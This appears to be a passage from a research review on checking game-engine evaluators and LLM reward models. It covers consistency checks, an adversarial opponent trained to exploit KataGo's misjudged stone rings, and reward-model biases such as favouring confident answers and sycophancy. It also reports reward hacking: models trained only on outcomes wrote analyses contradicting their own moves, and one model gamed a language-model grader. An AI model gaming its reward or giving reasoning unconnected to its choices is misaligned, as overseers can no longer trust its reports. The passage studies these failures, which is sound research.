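| Ruling out a bad training target | The visits of the training search | Annotators' choices on the same answers |
| Judging the steering | The solve rate on other puzzles | Accuracy on other questions |

Neither Sandmann and colleagues nor Nadaf ran such a test on a reward model. Nadaf's measure of depth would not detect a forgotten preference, because it records only when the difference approaches its final value, not any earlier preference for the other answer.

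A suitable test would use questions whose answers a program can check, and look for cases where the provisional reward is higher for the right answer but the final reward is higher for a wrong one. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8 after layer 31, and the last layer's MLP contributes −1.5 to the difference, leaving the right answer 0.7 behind. The layer sum identifies that MLP as the part that reversed the preference. Steering against whatever the MLP rewards, perhaps a confident tone, should then raise accuracy on other questions without causing many new errors.

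Chance is a bigger problem with reward models than in chess. A chess position often has 30 or more legal moves, so a layer whose scores are random rarely ranks the winning move first. With only two answers to compare, such a layer ranks the right one first half the time. If five layers gave independent random scores, at least one would rank the right answer first in 97% of pairs, and nearly every mistake would look forgotten. With one right answer among 16, the figure falls to 28%. The test should therefore use many wrong answers per question, and researchers should choose the layer on one half of the questions and count the forgotten cases on the other half.

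## Finding wrong scores without an answer key

The test for forgotten preferences needs questions with known answers, which are scarce in most areas where developers use reward models. But researchers can find some errors without known answers. If an engine gives the player to move a 70% chance of winning in one position and 20% in its mirror image, at least one figure is wrong. Researchers can also train an opponent to steer games towards positions that a network misjudges. Both methods have found large errors in programs that play far better than people.

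### Scores that contradict each other

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, test networks with rules that link the correct scores of related inputs:

P(x₁, x₂, …) implies Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here the x's are inputs, P is a relation between them that people can verify, the y's are the correct scores, and Q is a relation that must hold between those scores whenever P holds. For example, a team's chance of winning the World Cup can't be higher than its chance of surviving the group stage. If a network's scores violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. We can run this check without knowing the correct scores, but it doesn't show which score is wrong.

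They applied four such rules to chess. Swapping the colours, so that each side gets the other's position, must not change the score for the player to move. Rotating or reflecting the board must not change it either, if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and no castling. If a player has only one legal move, playing it must not change the score. Finally, playing the engine's recommended move must not lower the score, because the score already assumes good play, though in practice this check counts rises as well as falls.

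Fluri and colleagues tested rotations and reflections on 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces, and ran the other checks on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. To score each position, Leela ran 400 simulations and Stockfish 15.1 searched 81,000 positions, which made the two engines about equally strong. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the table shows how often two scores that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount.

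| Check | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |

The engines' figures aren't directly comparable because Stockfish gives the maximum score to any position it evaluates as practically won, while Leela gives it only to forced checkmates. This inflates Stockfish's differences.

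Large contradictions are rare in Leela, occurring in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). In one of these positions, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move allowed White a mating attack.

Leela's excellent result for swapped colours is probably weak evidence that the network learned this symmetry. Its input describes the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped copy produce nearly the same input.

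Search removes many contradictions. With a single node (effectively no search), 11.2% of Leela's scores changed by more than 0.25 after the recommended move. That fell to 0.2% with 400 simulations and 0.03% with 3,200. The network without search is the closest counterpart to a reward model, but some of its score changes aren't errors. The forgotten puzzles suggest that the value head's scores account for the policy head's mistakes, so playing the best move can correctly raise the score, a problem the rotation check doesn't have.

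Random testing also understates how bad the worst errors are. Fluri and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm for 20 generations. It starts from random positions, keeps those whose scores change most when the board is rotated by 180 degrees, and combines and alters them. With 1,600 simulations, differences above 0.75 occurred in 0.01% of random positions and in 0.08% to 0.2% of positions from three runs of the algorithm.

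### An opponent trained to win

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The strongest open Go program, KataGo, learned the game much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

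The opponent wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures.

| KataGo's search per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million take over an hour per move on good home hardware. But the opponent plays so badly apart from this one tactic that amateurs beat it. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the opponent's games and learned to build the rings himself. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since beaten several other programs the same way.

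In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. If that estimate had been right, it would have lost about ten games in a thousand instead of 973. The sudden drop is also inconsistent, because a correct score already allows for the opponent's best reply and shouldn't collapse when that reply comes. A program could find such a collapse in the game record without using the result.

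### Why the ring fools the network

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differ by one stone, which completes the ring in one position and breaks it in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (groups of numbers that the network computes for every point on the board) differed strongly. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels are a promising place to look, but the comparison doesn't show that they cause the wrong score.

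KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups. This weakness would be expected in a convolutional network like KataGo, which builds up its activations from neighbouring points. To test whether convolution was the cause, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a transformer, in which any point can draw information from any other. An adapted opponent still beat it in 78% of games. Convolution is therefore not the cause, although a transformer may also learn a local procedure.

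Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself gains little by exploring unusual positions. The training targets may also contribute. If both copies overlook the threat to the ring, the player with the ring wins, and a score of 99% matches the result. Training would then not correct the score until an opponent captured the ring.

### Partial defences

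In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of the training games, 0.08% at first. This worked against the original opponent, which won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

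Tseng and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences, the transformer and a nine-round training scheme. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent, and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table shows results for opponents trained against the defended networks.

| Defended network | Search per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 47% |
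| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 simulations | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 simulations | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 simulations | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 simulations | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. A separate opponent, trained from an early version of the original one, won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. All the opponents in the table still relied on rings, though the rings differed in size, position and contents. Human players find these variants almost identical and about equally easy to defend against, but networks trained on one variant didn't reliably defend against the next. Another opponent beat the KataGo network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations by exploiting a mistake unrelated to rings.

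The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and no published test seems to cover a later one, so it is uncertain whether current versions still have the weakness.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models have no opponent, but when answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one. Christian and colleagues did this with the ten models and the "greatest thing ever" prompt described earlier, then repeated it with prompts asking for the best and the worst thing ever.

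Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. This isn't necessarily an error, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question and "depends" is a defensible answer to both. The rule that one ranking should be the reverse of the other therefore has exceptions, unlike the rules for a chessboard.

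The prompt's wording also affected which words the models distinguished more sharply. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when the prompt asked for the best thing, and five did the reverse when it asked for the worst. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is better rather than which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

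A clearer sign of error is that common words tended to score higher. After allowing for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers found this effect in eight of the ten models when scoring answers for the worst thing ever, and in two when scoring answers for the best. How often people use a word has no obvious bearing on whether it names the worst thing ever. The effect may come from the base language model, which learned to predict frequent words.

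Models with similar training also disagreed. Two small models from the same developer had different favourites, with "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top in one and "freedom" and "opportunity" in the other. Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people on more than 7,000 topics from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two topics they rank higher. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between the models and the site's visitors. Ignoring ties, this means that two models disagreed on about 22% of pairs, while models and visitors disagreed on about 35%.

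If there were a correct order, two models that disagreed couldn't both be right, but nobody can show that love is greater than freedom. Other errors are hard to dispute. The site's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models' average rank for it was about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups often appear in rejected answers in the training data, so reward models learn to penalise the names themselves. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but a low score for naming a group of people is a fault on almost any view of what a reward model should do.

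Strings of several tokens are too numerous to score them all, so the researchers used the model's gradients to guide a search, much as the genetic algorithm guided the search for bad chess scores. In one model, they found a three-token string that scored 9.4 on a prompt where the best single token had scored 4.6. Many of the highest-scoring longer strings were ungrammatical.

### Biases in longer answers

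*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five kinds of bias in five reward models, including the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. It mostly used questions with known answers, which made it possible to separate bias from differences in correctness.

To test the effect of length, they gave each model a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a right answer that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded by a language model (477 words). The first three columns of the table show how often the reward model preferred the right answer. For the last column, which covers sycophancy, the researchers took questions that a reward model had answered correctly, added a wrong suggestion by the user to the prompt, and measured how often the model then favoured the user's answer.

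| Reward model | Concise right answer | Long right answer | Long, after correction | Agrees with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 58.3% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 30.8% |

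The older model did no better at normal length than guessing, which would give 50%, and simply preferred long answers. The four newer models were biased against long answers. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this went too far. Some of the drop may be justified, though, because the language model that padded the answers could have introduced mistakes.

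All five models also favoured confident wording. Starting the right answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered their accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The newer models generally did better when the right option came first in the question, and the older one did better when it came last. For the leading Skywork model, the gap was 24 points on mathematics problems but at most about three on the other three data sets.

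The evidence on style is weaker. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. But they pool answers to 2,400 different prompts, and rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. Some models may also write better answers than others, and those answers would deserve higher rewards. Comparing answers of similar quality to the same prompt would be a fairer test.

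### Removing a direction

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues take the difference between the average final activations of two groups of answers, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They scale it to length 1, which gives a direction p, and remove that direction from every new activation:

h′ = h − (p·h)p.

For a reward model with a linear head, the corrected reward is then

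r′ = r − (w·p)(p·h).

Suppose p points from direct to hedged answers, and w·p = −0.5, so hedging lowers the reward. A direct wrong answer has p·h = 1 and a reward of 4.0, while a hedged right answer has p·h = 5 and a reward of 3.0. The correction raises the first reward by 0.5 to 4.5 and the second by 2.5 to 5.5, so the right answer now scores higher.

The correction reduced the average loss of accuracy from hedging from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and the models still tended to score direct wording higher when they had ranked the underlying answers correctly. It reduced the effect of length in all five models, but the effect of answer order only in some. With the length correction, the models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the same kind of correction raised accuracy from 62.1%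 to 62.8%. Removing a large measured bias made little difference to the answers the models selected.

A direction can also carry useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and checked whether the reward model scored high confidence above the other levels on questions it could answer. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, removing only half of each direction left the correlation unchanged.

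Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the models' sycophancy toward mistaken users without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. They think style is too entangled with content to be removed along a single direction.

### Two checks for text

A consistency check on a reward model has to compare differences between rewards for the same prompt, because the rewards for each prompt include an arbitrary offset. For example, reversing the order of the cities in "Which city is further north, Paris or Montreal?" must not change the reward for "Paris" minus the reward for "Montreal".

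| Order in the question | "Paris" | "Montreal" | D | Predicted preference for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Montreal | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Montreal, Paris | 5.0 | 5.4 | −0.4 | 40% |

In this invented example, both rewards rise when the order changes, which is harmless. But D changes sign, so the reward model must be wrong in one of the two cases, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer. By contrast, swapping the order in which the two answers go into the reward model would test nothing. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so it passes by construction, as Leela nearly does when the colours are swapped.

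The second check rewords an answer without changing its meaning. Suppose "Take the tablets with food" scores 2.0 and "The tablets should be taken with food" scores 1.1. These scores imply that 71% of annotators would choose the first version. That might be true, because the first version is shorter and clearer. Rewording can make an answer better or worse, whereas rotating a chess position without pawns leaves its value exactly the same. The check therefore has to allow some difference between scores, and blind comparisons by annotators can establish how much. Counterfactual rewriting instead changes a property that might matter.

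Fluri and colleagues tested whether language models give consistent forecasts when a question is reworded. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases of each of 104 questions, and the team removed the faulty ones by hand. GPT-4's forecasts for the same event then differed by more than 0.2 in 12.5% of cases. Randomness explained less than a fifth of these differences. A prompt that made GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite more consistent raised the paraphrase failures to 17.3%, so passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. The team concedes that readers might interpret some of the paraphrases as different events.

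The choice of words to change also matters. In a network that predicts human rights violations from the facts of a legal case, rewording a random fact reversed only close decisions. Rewording the fact the network gave the most attention reversed half of its findings of no violation. A reward model could likewise pass a test that uses random paraphrases but fail one that targets the words that most influence its score.

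### Consistent but wrong

KataGo shows that an evaluator can perform excellently on average and still make enormous errors in particular positions, and this lesson transfers to reward models unchanged. The Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2 sides with a mistaken user on 31% of the questions it otherwise gets right. Rare errors also matter more than their frequency suggests. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited KataGo's weakness in three years of public use, but an opponent trained to win found it. A chatbot trained on a reward model resembles that opponent, because its training favours whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates.

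Consistency checks transfer to reward models if annotators judge whether two versions of an answer are equally good, which replaces the exact symmetry of a board game. Annotators aren't needed for changes that a program can verify, such as reordering the options in a question. But the checks can't detect an error that the network makes consistently. KataGo would probably misjudge a rotated ring of stones just as badly as the original, and a reward model that always penalises the name of a minority group will pass every test that keeps the name in both versions.

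A trained opponent can expose a Go evaluator's consistent errors because the rules determine who won. Searching for overrated answers also works with reward models, but it only finds possible errors. A program can confirm that a high-scoring answer gets the arithmetic wrong. If the answer is merely flattering or oddly worded, someone has to decide what it should have scored before calling the reward an error.

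## Checking explanations against engines and people

Researchers can also test an explanation on the people who read it. A reader who understands why an evaluator prefers one position to another should be able to predict its preferences in new cases. If the evaluator judges better than the reader, the reader's own judgment should also improve. In chess, readers who learn to predict an engine's preferences usually become better judges too, because the best engines are stronger than any person. With a reward model, a reader may learn to predict its mistakes without judging any better.

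### Looking for concepts without names

The concept probes described earlier test for concepts that people already know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

From a given position, AlphaZero's search returns the line it would play and many worse ones. The method looks for a direction v in one layer's activations that is stronger along the chosen line:

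minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every depth t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and of a worse one. (The conditions need some positive margin in practice, because v = 0 would satisfy them all.) If the chosen line works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off a move or more later, which leaves fewer directions that fit by accident.

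The method needs no labels, but it requires search, and it concerns the choice of moves more than the score. Schut and colleagues used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They looked for concepts in the last layer of the network's shared body and in a layer of the policy head. In both layers, activations varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmaster games (8,269 against 7,857 in the shared body). The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones, though greater variety doesn't necessarily mean useful knowledge.

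### Two filters

Most of the directions this procedure finds are either familiar or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore first checked whether another network could learn from them. For each direction, they collected prototypes, positions where it separates AlphaZero's line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero whose top move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, and measured how often the two versions agreed on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the directions.

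Students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought them to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. But the prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues rebuilt each direction from k basis directions, taken once from human games and once from AlphaZero's, and computed

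novelty = (error with the human basis) − (error with AlphaZero's basis).

They kept a direction only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 initial directions, about 17 would pass both filters. The comparison may favour AlphaZero's basis because the directions came from AlphaZero's games. An idea with a high novelty score may still be known to some chess players.

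### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

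| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If the 13 concepts are the units, this pattern of results and a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, rather than the seven their figure implies. A sign test of 8 rises against 2 falls gives p = 0.11.

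Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players. They assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second set shouldn't have been systematically easier. But the grandmasters may have done better because they had warmed up, or because the examples had taught them to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible to it because they look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions would have helped show whether the improvement came from the chosen examples. The student networks had this comparison. Without it for the grandmasters, the study is a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues call it.

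In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black's pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop but ends up better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. With the pawn still on h7, White would be lost, which anyone with an engine can check by moving the pawn back. It is much harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues loosely describe the concept as tactical threats that serve a long-term improvement of the pieces, and they concede that this may not capture everything. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

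An attempt to extend the approach to Leela had weaker results. Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder on pairs of good and bad lines, reserving some features for what the two lines share and others for what differs between them (*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, 2024). A probe on all the features separated good lines from bad ones with an F₁ of only 0.58. Some features seemed to mark rook threats or piece safety, but Poupart picked these examples by hand and didn't test them on players.

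### Written reasoning, claim by claim

A chess engine can check the reasons a language model gives for a move. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to analyse several candidate moves in a fixed format. For each candidate, the model states whether the move is a capture or a check, the position's value in pawns, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. The fixed format lets a simple program extract each claim and compare it with the rules or with Stockfish's analysis.

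A stated win rate earns full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, and nothing if it is off by more than 10. In between, the credit falls in a straight line, so a model that claims 87% where Stockfish finds 82% gets

1 − (5 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1) ≈ 0.5.

The first four moves of the continuation have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model earns credit as long as it follows the principal variation. The final check is whether the recommended move has the highest win rate in the model's own analysis.

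Kim and colleagues compared three stages of training on two eight-billion-parameter models. In the first stage, the models only imitate worked examples. The second adds reinforcement learning that rewards the final move, and the third rewards the move and the claims together.

| Model and training | Best move found | Error in win rate (points) | Overlap with principal variation | Move agrees with own win rates |
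|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Qwen, reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 37.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 34.1% | 97.8% |
| Llama, reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 | 33.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 36.2% | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled the rate of correct moves but made the written analysis worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that nearly 70% of the Llama model's moves contradicted its own win rates. Some of the decline in the analysis may come from missing win rates rather than wrong ones, because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points.

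The same thing happened in school mathematics with a much smaller model. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched their own reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Rewarding the intermediate arithmetic as well maintained the accuracy and raised the share of matching solutions to 88.9%.

Engine checks show whether the claims about the position are true, but not whether those claims led to the move. The table gives a reason to doubt that they did, since the two rewarded versions of each model found the best move almost equally often although one wrote far better analysis. A model could choose a move first and then write the highest win rate next to it. One way to test this is to change the stated win rate from 87% to 40% partway through the text, let the model continue, and see whether it still recommends the move.

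Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the engine with a language model. They trained the Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini grading its reasoning for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other language models rated the resulting analyses at 2.2 and 2.6 out of 5 on average, against 3.4 and 3.5 for the engine-checked version. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades had drifted into a rambling, self-questioning style, which apparently scored well because it resembled careful thought. Language models worked better for evaluating analyses than for training the model that wrote them. On 50 analyses, one person's ratings correlated at 0.69 to 0.89 with those of Claude Opus 4.6, though that was a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini and nothing was being trained to raise its ratings.

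### Best play and the player's own play

Even a correct win rate from Stockfish can mislead a player, because it assumes strong play. Suppose a sacrifice wins by force but needs four exact moves, any slip loses, and the player finds each move 80% of the time. The sacrifice has an expected score of 1 under best play but only 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for this player. A quiet move that leads to an easy draw scores 0.5 in both cases. The engine recommends the sacrifice, although this player would score more on average with the quiet move.

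Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, estimate this second kind of value. They retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from human games, with the players' rating as an extra input, so that it predicts what people of a given strength will play and how their games end. If V(s) is the expected result for such a player in position s, and Q(s, a) the expected result if an adviser chooses move a and the player carries on alone, then the advice is worth

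Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The best single piece of advice is the move with the largest Δ, which may differ from Stockfish's choice.

In simulated games, one such move raised the win rate by over two percentage points more than Stockfish's move for players rated 800, and by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. Simulation is a lenient test here because the network that picks the move also plays the rest of the game. Narayanan and colleagues therefore recruited 20 players for 600 games against the network. Each game began just after Stockfish's move, the network's recommendation, or an ordinary human move. The recommendation did significantly better than both alternatives for players rated below 2000, beating Stockfish's move by more than 35 points at the lowest level, but made no difference for the strongest players.

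Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where they predicted a gain of at least 20 points at every level. The network underestimated the gain for weak players and overestimated it for strong ones. Choosing positions with high predictions tends to select overestimates, which may explain the error for strong players but not the one for weak players. The simulations also show that the effect is much smaller in ordinary positions.

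The players received moves, not explanations, but the result is relevant to explanations too. Whether an explanation improves a person's play depends partly on the person. "White is winning because of the attack on the king" may accurately explain an engine's score and still be poor advice for someone who can't carry out the attack.

### Preferences in words

For reward models, several methods produce explanations as written principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives principles from preference data and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also learns readable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead describes what the preference model itself has inferred, in natural language that people can edit.

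Descriptions like these can be tested on choices that weren't used to write them. Suppose the description is "annotators prefer answers that admit uncertainty". A person or a language model reads it, then predicts which answer the annotators chose in new pairs. If the predictions are no better than predictions made without the description, then the description doesn't help explain the annotators' choices.

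A reward model may have learned a cruder rule than its annotators followed, or kept a bias from pretraining, so a description of the annotators' choices doesn't by itself explain the model. Explaining the model requires running the test on its own choices, which are easy to collect because it can score any number of pairs. Running the test on both sets of choices would show where the two differ. If "prefers answers that admit uncertainty" predicts the annotators' choices but not the reward model's, the model has failed to learn a pattern in its training data.

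### Critiques that come with a score

The chess results are a reason to be cautious about treating the critiques that generative reward models write as a substitute for these checks. Kim and colleagues found that text written before an answer can become disconnected from that answer when training rewards only the answer. They didn't study reward models, but a developer who trains a generative reward model solely on whether it picks the preferred answer creates the same conditions.

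If a critique contains its own ratings, a program can check whether they agree with the score, just as it can compare a chess move with the stated win rates without using an engine. Checking whether the critique is true is harder, because a remark like "the tone is cold" has to be judged by several annotators who haven't seen the score. The poor results with GPT-4o-mini suggest that a language model shouldn't replace these annotators unless its judgments have been checked against people's.

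A critique can be true and consistent with the score but still have had no effect on it. Suppose a model writes that the date in an answer is wrong, then scores the answer 3 out of 10. One can edit the critique to say the date is right and let the model continue from there. The score depends on the critique if it rises to 7, for example, whereas a score that stays at 3 shows that the sentence made no difference. But this test doesn't explain why the model wrote the criticism. A model with a bias against long answers might call every long answer "unfocused" and then mark it down for lack of focus. The score would depend on the critique, but the real reason for the low score would be the answer's length. Rewriting the answers to different lengths and counting how often "unfocused" appears could expose this bias.

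### Predicting the score

The simplest way to test an explanation with people is to see whether it helps them predict what the evaluator will do. This test works unchanged for reward models, because the predictions can be checked against the model's own scores. Each prediction should compare two answers to the same prompt.

A test of whether an explanation helps people predict a reward model's preferences needs a control group, because people can often guess which answer the model prefers without any explanation. If they are right 75% of the time unaided and 80% with the explanation, detecting the difference takes about 1,090 predictions per group (for an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% level). On pairs where the reward model goes against common sense, the unaided rate might be 30% and the rate with a good explanation 60%, so about 40 predictions per group would be enough. People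 also need explanations most for these pairs. The control group should read something too, such as an explanation of a different reward model, in case reading any text makes people look more closely.

Successful prediction doesn't prove that the explanation names the cause. For that, one needs the rewriting experiments described earlier.

### Judging better

Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would play, so the test measured how well the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero. Because AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, the researchers could also treat the test as a measure of whether the grandmasters' chess had improved.

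A person who learns to agree with a reward model may become a worse judge. People who learned the rule "choose the longer answer" would accurately predict the preferences of the older model that Fein and colleagues tested, but the rule would also make them tend to reject correct answers that are concise.

The search for unnamed concepts runs into the same problem. A researcher could adapt the method of Schut and colleagues by putting pairs of answers in place of lines of play and requiring

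v·(h⁺ − h⁻) ≥ 1,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the answers that the reward model scores higher and lower. In the last layer this would teach little, because the reward head's own weights w, suitably scaled, satisfy every such condition. The search would have to use earlier layers or small groups of similar pairs. Testing whether a student network can learn the concept carries over directly, with an earlier or smaller reward model as the student. For novelty, answers written by people could stand in for human games.

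Suppose all this works and produces a set of answer pairs in which the reward model consistently scores one answer higher for no reason that anyone can name. In chess, such a pattern might be a discovery like the bishop's detour to g5, and the engine's lines show what it achieves. In a reward model, it might be a subtle virtue that most readers overlook, or a leftover from the training data like the penalty for web addresses. The student network doesn't help distinguish these two cases, because it would learn either pattern equally well, and neither does the score, because it is high in both.

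Testing for improvement therefore requires a standard of good judgement that doesn't come from the reward model. For facts, mathematics and exact instructions, researchers can use an answer key. One group studies the reward model's patterns, a control group studies random pairs, and both groups then judge new answers that can be checked against the key. For practical advice, the standard can be how well people do when they follow it. If a reward model scores one set of instructions for repairing a bicycle brake above another, researchers can give each set to 50 beginners and count the working brakes. As with advice to chess players, the result may depend on who follows the instructions, since a beginner may struggle with a version that suits a mechanic. For a condolence letter, the nearest equivalent is the recipients' reactions, though these measure only which letter people like better.

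## Board evaluators and reward models with a planted answer

When no outside standard exists, researchers can create one by writing a rule, using it to label the training data, and training a reward model on the labels. They then know how the labels were produced, but not necessarily what the network learned, because another rule may fit the same labels.

### Learned rewards in small worlds

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games where a program computes the true reward. In one game, an agent moves around an 11×11 grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The network receives pictures of the grid before and after each move.

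The game's own code finds the block in the earlier picture and checks whether the agent covers it in the later one. But the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel showed that the earlier picture hardly mattered. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network output 0 whenever a block was visible in the later picture and 1 otherwise. This shortcut would work in the game because an agent standing on the block hides it. They tested the guess on grids that never occur in the game.

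| Grid | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two blocks, one just reached | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many blocks | 1 | Negative |

The guess held up. The team found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network responded mainly to the score display, which changes when the reward arrives. These networks learned the wrong rule even though they had trained on exact rewards, without the noise in human choices.

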